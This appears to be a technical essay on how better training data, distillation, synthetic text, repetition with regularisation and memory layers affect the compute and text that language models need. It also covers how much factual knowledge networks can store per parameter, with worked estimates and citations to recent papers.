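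The main evidence on the other side comes from studies that measure loss. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues explained all but a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000-fold gain without varying the data, which seems to suggest that better data contributed very little over more than a decade. One of the coauthors has rejected this reading, and the paper offers data only as one possible explanation for the remaining gap. The revised estimate doubles that gap, and the extrapolation's uncertainty is far larger than either figure.

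A better reason to discount this evidence is that loss may not reflect improvements in training data. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Replacing ordinary web pages with clear explanations of school science may improve a model's answers to science questions without helping it predict the next word of a newspaper article.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied a common filtering method in which developers train a classifier to tell a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary web text, then keep the web pages it scores highest. For most of the high-quality sets, stricter filtering raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But the model's loss on the high-quality documents often got worse. With two of the sets, the loss was higher after strict filtering than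 after training on unfiltered text.

The classifier causes this result because it gives higher scores to documents that are common in the high-quality set and rare on the web. The selected pages therefore don't match the high-quality set as a whole, which also contains documents that resemble ordinary web pages. The highest-scoring pages happen to be similar to the test questions. When Nait Saada and colleagues used ARC-Easy itself as the high-quality set, the model did best on ARC-Easy and its loss on that set also fell.

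Widely used datasets are similarly biased towards tests. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter whose examples of good text include instructions and question-and-answer documents, chosen for their quality and range of topics. Training on text selected by a filter like this can improve a model's scores because the model learns the format of a test as well as because the pages are more informative, and a higher score doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

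Older models sometimes beat newer ones, and data may again be the reason. The commenter who criticised the ablations notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reaches a given HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the compute that two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, need. The commenter presents this as a large gain made without distillation, synthetic data or benchmark-like text. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about twenty times as much book text as the collection used for the other two. Better methods that DeepMind never published would explain the gap equally well, so the comparison doesn't show whether data or methods caused it.

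Recent gains are easier to attribute to data than to scale-dependent algorithms. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little, and scale-dependent algorithms produce larger gains only as compute grows. However, part of the improvement in capabilities came from post-training, which neither set of experiments covers.

Architecture and its interaction with scale seem to matter most for predicting a fixed collection of text, while better data has probably contributed more than better designs to answering fairly easy questions, at least up to 10^19 FLOP. Question answering is a closer measure of broad knowledge than loss is, but OLMES doesn't test recall of rare facts. Strict data filters may harm such recall, because they can remove all of the few web pages on which a rare fact appears.

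### Data improvements at larger scales

The factor of 12 could shrink or grow in larger training runs. Filtering throws text away, which matters little when a developer has only enough compute to train on a small part of the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when compute is plentiful relative to text. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained networks of different sizes on each version for many passes.

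The smallest network, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Networks with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Large networks even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. A shuffled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words go together, and a large enough network seems able to use that without imitating the scrambled grammar.

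The same reversal occurs in models that learn from images and captions. LAION's filter keeps about a tenth of the image-caption pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that it helps at low compute. At higher compute, training has to repeat the filtered pairs dozens of times, and the unfiltered collection eventually gives better results.

The reversal in text may be far off. From trials with up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could overtake RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of it, at about 10^30 FLOP, which is ten thousand times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The prediction is also based mainly on loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues' results suggest that filtering could continue to raise test scores beyond that point.

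Differences between modern datasets already look smaller in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues report that most common web datasets differ in compute efficiency by at most a factor of three at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, although the DataComp-LM paper claims a tenfold gain for its dataset.

A second effect works in the opposite direction, because newer datasets are also much larger. At the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were just enough for the largest runs in the 2026 grid. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 200 passes through OpenWebText. A modern dataset's advantage over such a small one should therefore grow with scale, even if its pages were no better.

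### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers can also improve training data by having one model write text for another. In distillation, a small model, called the student, learns from another model, called the teacher. The student sometimes trains on text the teacher has written and sometimes on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 5%, the student learns more than it would from a page that only contains "Paris". Synthetic data is a broader term for any machine-written training text, such as exercises, worked solutions and rewritten web pages.

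Both methods can greatly reduce the compute used to train the student, but the total depends on what the analyst counts. Let U be the compute needed to reach the same performance by ordinary training, S the student's own training compute, G the compute used to generate the data, T the compute used to train the teacher, and n the number of students that share the teacher. Then

compute multiplier = U / (S + G + T/n)

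For DistilBERT, suppose U and T both equal 1, S is 0.03 and G is negligible. Counting only the student's training gives a multiplier of 33. Including the teacher's training reduces it to 0.97, so a developer who wanted only that one small model would have saved no compute. If the same teacher is used for ten students, the multiplier is 7.7, and with a hundred it is 25. Distillation saves compute for a developer who already has the teacher, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same capability from scratch with so little compute.

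Generating the text can also take a lot of compute. A teacher with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOP to generate one token, at two FLOP per parameter. A student with 3 billion parameters uses about 18 billion FLOP to train on that token. If the student trains on each token only once, generating the text takes almost eight times as much compute as training on it. The generation compute per student falls as more projects use the same dataset.

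Because public records usually include only S, estimates based on published models count distillation as software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also credits distillation with most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models.

Distillation can't explain all the rapid progress in those estimates. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast rates. How well they excluded these models depends on what developers disclose, and even leading models may have been distilled from others without disclosure. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

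Neither the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues nor the 2026 grid included synthetic data, so the factor of 12 mostly reflects better collection and filtering of web pages. Synthetic text might increase that factor even without a stronger teacher. The commenter on Byrnes's essay lists a recent method in which a model rephrases texts on knowledge and mathematics, which worked better than repeating the originals. If the rephrasing model is no stronger than the one in training and already exists for other purposes, the main extra compute is G, and any reduction in total compute beyond that is a true saving.

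## Experiments on learning from a limited amount of text

With plentiful compute, researchers have cut the text needed to reach a given prediction loss by a factor of about 4 in one set of experiments and 13 in another, each measured against its own baseline. Both results used at least ten thousand times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text. Using more compute to save text may still become attractive, because text is getting scarce relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The compute-optimal amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so at that pace it would double every year.

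### The limit implied by scaling laws

A developer who is short of text can train a larger network instead. Under the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, this works only up to a point. In a compute-optimal model αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size penalty is β/α times the text penalty, and the two penalties add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters the size penalty disappears. The text penalty can then grow to the old total before the loss gets any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that gives the original loss,

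B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants A, B and E drop out, so the factor is the same for small and large models. The Chinchilla paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published figure and found that the exponents were inaccurate, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give about 7. Changing either exponent by its standard error keeps the result between 6.6 and 7.8.

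Most of the saving comes early, while the cost keeps rising. The table uses the corrected exponents and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Parameters | Text needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 160 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | Unlimited |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a version of this argument with a factor of about 10. He estimates that people's advantage in sample efficiency is between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That seems right as an objection to closing the gap only by enlarging today's networks, but the factor of about 10 depends on several assumptions.

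One is that the original model was compute-optimal. Many developers now use far more text than that, and they could give up more of it. Apertus 70B read about 214 tokens per parameter, where the usual rule prescribes 20. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, unlimited parameters would have reduced its need for text about 33-fold. (Those constants come from a different dataset and training method, so this is only a rough illustration.)

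The formula may also be wrong when a model's parameters and training text are far out of balance. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted it to two large grids of training runs and found errors of several per cent where the imbalance was greatest. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which makes extra parameters more useful when there is more text. The derivation still holds because the power applies to the whole sum, but the exponents change, giving a factor of 7.7 on one grid and only 2.7 on the other.

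The most important assumption is that the training method stays the same and reads each token once. B and β describe how well a particular method learns from text. A method that halved B would need 6.7 times less text to reach the same loss at any network size, and the derivation doesn't rule out such a method. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, proposes one candidate, which is to train enormous networks with very large steps on small, diverse datasets, in the hope that they settle on general patterns. The essay's own confidence rating is "unlikely". Networks trained this way would also memorise little of their text, which would make them a poor store of facts.

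### Repeating the text

The simplest change is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 networks to measure how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. With the same compute, a network with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens. Four passes therefore reduce the text needed by three quarters, with a small increase in loss that would take about 10% more compute to offset under the early scaling law.

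Further passes are worth less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the D in the scaling law with an effective amount of text. For U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, it is

D_eff = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

where 15 is a rounded constant from their fit. Four passes count as 3.7 times the unique text, sixteen passes as 10.5 times, and no number of passes can count as more than 16 times. On 100 million tokens, the best results came from 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a compute-optimal run would use, which took about 7,000 times as much compute.

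In the formula, the value of extra passes fades to zero and never turns negative, but in practice too much repetition does harm. The network starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training passages and gets worse at predicting new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this and left most of the affected runs out of their fit. They suspected that better regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) would prevent it.

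Kim and colleagues tested this idea two years later by training networks on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually raised the loss, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a network keeps only what its training text continually reinforces. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as networks grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

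Kim and colleagues got a second gain from ensembles. They separately trained several networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, then averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns different patterns in the text, and averaging combines them.

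| Method | Estimated best loss | Reduction in text, extrapolated | Reduction in text, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The extrapolated figures are estimates for infinitely large networks and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The measured figures are more reliable and come from a single network of 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five. The factor of 5.17 is not comparable with the limit of 7 to 8.5, because the baseline here already used an oversized network and many passes over the text. The total saving is probably larger than the limit when measured against a compute-optimal model that reads its text once.

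The ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each of its five networks made 16 passes over the text, twice as many as suited a single network. That is roughly 10,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP that a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens takes. A developer with enough text could have used the same compute to train a billion-parameter network on 21 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many.

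The final model can be small. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate synthetic text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of real and synthetic text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. As with other kinds of distillation, the total compute includes training the ensemble.

Whether the gains carry over to commercial scale is uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest a roughly constant saving in data beyond that. Frontier models are now trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. In one larger test, the researchers continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models beat a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection, which they report as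 a 17.5-fold saving. The ensemble scored 10 points higher than the default method did with 4 billion tokens, but about 4 of those points came from smaller batches alone, an advantage the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have.

### The Slowrun and other ways to use extra passes

The Slowrun, a benchmark from the company Q Labs, reverses the rules of the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reached a loss that the benchmark's baseline, taken from nanochat, would need 12.9 times as much text to match.

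They built their ensemble with less compute than Kim and colleagues did, by taking its members from one long training run rather than training each from scratch. During the run, they repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps and saved a copy of the network each time the steps became small. Large steps push the network away from its current solution, so the copies differ enough to be worth combining. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they used a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy.

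After 56 passes, this method matched an ordinary ensemble trained for 256, so it uses less compute than other ensembles. The record still took about 10^21 FLOP, from 960 passes with a network of 1.8 billion parameters. That is about 24 times the compute of the nanochat run that matched GPT-2. Using the finished ensemble also requires running many networks for every token.

Much of the difference between the factor of 12.9 and Kim and colleagues' 3.75 probably comes from the baseline, since an ordinary ensemble already scores about 10 on the Slowrun scale. Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold saving on three question-answering tests, but this figure is uncertain because it converts small differences in accuracy into amounts of text. The best version averaged 66.0% and the ordinary ensemble 64.4%, with standard errors of a little over one point on each test.

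Varying the text between passes takes less compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. It roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. The largest gain on a test was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model's score only rose from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

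Xu and colleagues also found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, owed most of their large apparent advantage in learning from repeated text to comparisons with badly regularised ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42.

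In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a wider set of variations, such as replacing random tokens, predicting the text from right to left, and predicting a token further ahead than the next one. These delayed overfitting enough to make hundreds of passes over the same text useful, and combinations worked better than single variations. Like the other methods based on repetition, they let a developer train on less text by using more compute.

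### Rewriting the text

A developer can also have a language model write new versions of the available documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group reused its 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. A network of 300 million parameters trained on the mixture of original and rewritten text reached a loss that would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the factor to 1.64. The best method raised it to 1.80 by splitting each document into pieces and inserting machine-written explanations of how each piece leads to the next.

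The Llama model generated about 3.7 billion tokens for the plain rewrites, which takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, more than the entire nanochat run. Llama was also trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, and it can add facts that the original documents don't contain. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to hold for a generator trained only on the same text, if there is enough text and compute to make it capable, but they couldn't test this at such a small scale.

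Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs little outside help. As described in a LessWrong essay that disagrees with Byrnes, the method first finds pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training collection. A model then learns to write one document of each pair from the other, and developers apply it to the whole collection to produce new documents. The only outside component is the model that measures how similar two documents are. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it doesn't directly use the fact that two of them may express the same idea in different ways.

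Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, much closer to commercial scale than the other experiments. Training on the synthetic documents worked better than repeating the original ones. On question-answering tests, it gave up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much unique text. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of unique text, this best result is equivalent to having about 6 times as much (20^0.6), so the synthetic documents replaced much less than 60% of the missing text.

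The runs used the same number of tokens in the final training, but that count leaves out the compute for finding pairs, training the writing model and generating the documents. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining therefore also uses extra compute to reduce the amount of text it needs. A rewritten document may help a network learn a fact by presenting it in a new way, but the method can do only so much for broad knowledge, because a fact that appears nowhere in the collection can get into the new documents only by chance.

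### A warm-up on cellular automata

One method seems to reduce both the text and the compute needed. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work the same essay summarises, trained networks on patterns from cellular automata before training them on any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to a rule about their neighbours. Each training sequence followed a different random rule, so a network could predict it only by working out the rule from the steps so far. Lee and colleagues compressed the patterns and used the resulting file sizes to discard those that were too simple or too chaotic.

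Networks first trained on about 160 million tokens of such patterns then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Their final perplexity (the exponential of the loss, measured with natural logarithms) was up to 6% lower, which is a fall in loss of about 0.06. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text helped less.

Cellular automata contain no facts about the world, so the networks must have learned something more general. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens. The networks had probably learned to infer a rule from earlier tokens and apply it to later ones. That skill reduces the compute needed for later learning, but it doesn't replace any of the text a network needs to learn facts. It is also unclear whether the benefit would persist in a commercial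 run, since a network trained on trillions of tokens has many chances to learn the same skill from language.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, which is roughly what a child has heard by the age of twelve. Much of the official training text is transcribed speech, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

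Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier and David Samuel won both of these tracks in 2023. Their model was trained to fill in hidden words, and it learned how much each layer should draw on every earlier layer instead of relying mainly on the one just before it. The 2024 winner was a single network trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Filling in hidden words lets a network use the words on both sides of a gap, while predicting the next word gives it practice at writing.

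Some of the progress in BabyLM also came from compute. In 2024, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, even though all entries had the same limit on words. For 2025, the organisers capped training at ten passes through the text, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of a better method from that of longer training.

The competition gives better evidence about grammar than about knowledge. One of its main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The best models trained on 100 million words get well over 80% of the pairs right. The organisers later added EWoK, which uses a similar format to test basic knowledge of the physical and social world, and the 2024 winner scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Grammatical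 patterns occur in almost every sentence, so even a small collection contains thousands of examples of each, whereas people rarely write down basic facts such as that a dropped cup falls.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) cites EWoK along with two other tests that go beyond grammar. COMPS tests whether a model knows the properties of familiar things and can extend them to new members of a category, and the third tests whether it can keep track of objects as a text describes changes to them. None of the three covers the kind of specific fact that SimpleQA-Verified does. Nor do the tests in the Stanford and Slowrun experiments, which cover everyday physical reasoning and school science. A collection of 100 million words leaves out most such specific facts, and a model cannot learn them from that text however many passes it makes. A developer who wants a model with broad knowledge can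 use these methods to get more out of each document, but still needs a collection large enough to contain the facts.

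## Experiments on how networks store facts

A network that has learned to add can add numbers that never appeared in its training text, but it can't work out the year in which a particular museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) points out that if the year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits. Better reasoning doesn't reduce that number. The year has to appear in the training text and take up room in the parameters. Broad knowledge therefore requires some minimum amount of training text and parameters, however good the learning algorithm is. Current training uses far more than this minimum because networks have to be trained on a fact many times before they can recall it, and they use only part of their parameters' storage capacity.

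### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured fact storage using short English biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and gender independently at random, which gives 47.6 bits of information per person.

A network's predictions show how much of this information it has stored. There were 200 possible birthplaces, so a network that knows nothing about a person gives the right one a probability of about 1/200. If the probability rises to 1 after training, the network has stored log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. If it rises to one half, the network has stored 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these gains and divided by the number of parameters.

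The researchers trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When the training text mentioned each fact about 1,000 times, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 mentions, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width had little effect on capacity. With 1,000 mentions, capacity stayed about the same even when the researchers removed the feed-forward layers, which many regard as the main store of facts.

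Rounding the trained networks' parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, so better storage at that precision could raise capacity from 2 bits per parameter to at most 8.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small networks on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits of information and no patterns. They increased the number of strings until the total amount a network memorised stopped growing. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

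The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a network retains about its strings, and they repeated the strings far more often than Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their facts. A network of 6.9 million parameters reaches its capacity at about 36,000 strings, and a full training run of a million steps would repeat each one more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, but their networks also have to learn English and connect each fact to a name in order to answer questions about it. Their figure of 2 is therefore more relevant to broad knowledge. Neither figure is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

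### Recall in commercial-scale models

Larger models also recall more facts in practice. Li tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well-known to very obscure. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. For mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result that networks with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than ordinary networks, although they used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. The scores of DeepSeek's three models on SimpleQA-Verified also rise with total parameters.

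Among models of the same size, scores on Li's questions rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, an increase that could be due to chance. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points per month. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but not more facts.

Li's data rule out a doubling every 3.5 months, the rate reported for reasoning tests, but not a slower improvement. The top of the 95% interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year. Ten times the parameters adds about 15 points, so that gain would be equivalent to having 1.8 times as many parameters each year. The choice of questions may also exaggerate the effect of model size, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

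### Why rare facts are hard to learn

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. Models answered more accurately when more documents mentioned both. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to reach competitive accuracy on questions with little support in the training text.

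Some facts about famous subjects are still hard to learn. Li's study tested models on places and institutions with entries in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia. The models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding years. Many texts mention a famous bridge without giving its opening date. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that common evaluation practices hide how models perform on rare facts.

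Forgetting explains much of the difficulty of learning facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues continued training OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage immediately made the correct completions of related test sentences more probable. The probability then fell as training on other text continued, quickly at first and then more slowly.

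When a fact appears often in the training text, a network learns more from each mention than it forgets before the next, until the fact becomes its most likely answer. If the gaps are too long, the network forgets what it gained before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extrapolation, and their estimate was dozens of times shorter with 128 sequences per training step than with 2,048. The threshold for a real fact probably also depends on how many related facts appear in the text.

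The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained more from each mention of a fact than the 1-billion-parameter one. Size may therefore help with rare facts partly because each mention has a larger effect, and not only because there is more room to store them. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Flash could hold about 570 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. V4-Flash has to store much else, but lack of room seems unlikely to be why it misses 70% of the questions on SimpleQA-Verified.

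Networks also have to learn how to recall facts before they can learn individual ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained networks on similar invented biographies. The networks first learned which answers were common overall, then made no visible progress for a while before they began to learn about individuals. During the stall, they developed attention patterns that link a question about a person to that person's name. When the researchers gave a new network the patterns from a trained one, the stall disappeared.

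The stall lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It was shorter when the data mentioned some people more often than others, and changing this mix during training left the network with even more knowledge after the same number of steps. A developer could therefore save some compute by reordering the data.

### Rewriting facts and removing junk

Varied wording in the training text helps a network use the facts it stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, the networks stored almost as many bits as those trained on varied biographies. But earlier work had found that networks trained on fixed biographies could answer almost no questions about the people. They had learned to continue a particular paragraph without connecting the birthday in it to the person. Training on many versions of each biography solved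 this problem and took up no extra capacity.

Chang and colleagues also compared exact copies with paraphrases. Copies raised the probability of the right answer more at first, but that gain faded faster, and the two gains were about equal by the end of the test.

Useless text in the training data can greatly reduce how much a network learns from the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each mentioned too rarely for the network to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the networks had stored one twentieth as many bits about those facts as networks trained without the junk. When every useful biography began with a special marker, they stored half as many. A web address at the start of each page might serve the same purpose in ordinary training text. Junk that repeated the same few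 facts did not reduce the amount stored.

### From a billion facts to FLOP

Together, these results give an estimate of the compute needed to teach a network a given number of facts. Suppose a developer wants it to learn a billion facts, each containing 8 bits and taking 15 tokens to mention. The bit and token figures are close to the averages for the invented biographies. With 100 exposures per fact, the network has a capacity of 1 bit per parameter.

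- Parameters: 10^9 facts × 8 bits ÷ 1 bit per parameter = 8 × 10^9
- Tokens: 10^9 facts × 100 exposures × 15 tokens = 1.5 × 10^12
- Training compute: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The result is slightly more than the training compute of EngGPT2 and about 1% of that of Apertus 70B. For F facts of b bits, with k exposures of t tokens each and a capacity of r bits per parameter, the formula is

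C ≈ 6 × (Fb/r) × (Fkt) = 6F²bkt/r

The compute needed to train a network grows with the square of the number of facts it stores. Storing ten times as many facts takes a network ten times as large and ten times as much text, and every token passes through every parameter, so compute rises a hundredfold.

The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's other results to the same billion facts.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
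|---|---|---|---|
| 100 exposures | 8 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| 1,000 exposures | 4 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 100 exposures, 32 experts | 12 billion (1.1 billion active) | 1.5 trillion | 9.5 × 10^21 |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 16 billion | 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 300 exposures, seven eighths junk, nothing marked | 24 billion | 36 trillion | 5.2 × 10^24 |

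With 1,000 exposures the network can be half the size, but training takes five times as much compute. Storing the most bits per parameter therefore does not minimize training compute, although the smaller network takes less compute to run.

Better hardware lowers the price of each FLOP but doesn't change any of these rows. At the price paid for EngGPT2, the first case would cost about €630,000. Better algorithms can increase r, reduce k or, as with mixtures of experts, send each token through fewer parameters. Better data can reduce t by stating facts more briefly and reduce k by varying the wording. Removing the junk in the last row would cut the compute 72-fold. Cleaning real web text would probably reduce the compute by less, because a network can distinguish an advertisement from an encyclopedia article more easily than one invented biography from another.

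The developer's choice of facts fixes only F and b. If a network could learn each fact from a single mention and fill 8-bit parameters completely, it would need 1 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens and 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/800 of the FLOP in the first case. That is the theoretical minimum for a network that uses all its parameters on every token. A network that retrieves only the stored facts it needs could use even less.

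### Memory layers and lookup tables

A memory layer is a large table of trainable entries, each with a key and a value. For each token, the network forms a query, finds the few keys most similar to it and combines their values. Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) built each key from two halves. With 1,024 options for each half, there are about a million keys, but the network has to compare the query with only 2,048 halves. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and ran twice as fast.

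*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) added up to 128 billion memory parameters to a network of 1.3 billion. On factual questions, the resulting network came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ten times as much compute. With a smaller memory of about a million entries, networks generally matched ordinary ones trained with two to four times as much compute. Memory layers also stored facts better than extra experts did. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, a 373-million-parameter network scored 17.7 on its own, 19.9 as a mixture of experts and 28.1 with a memory, although the mixture of experts had more total parameters than the network with a memory.

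These FLOP comparisons leave out the time needed to fetch the entries. Berges and colleagues had to write new code to use nearly all of an H100's memory bandwidth, because the standard software reached only about an eighth of that. Bandwidth has also grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so newer chips will help memory layers less than they help ordinary layers.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek design with a simpler lookup. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into row numbers in a table, and the network reduces the influence of any entry that doesn't fit the context. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the program can fetch entries in advance from the host computer's ordinary memory, which is more plentiful than the accelerator's own. A table of 100 billion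 parameters stored there slowed two test networks by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes pooling memory for these tables to reduce hardware costs further.

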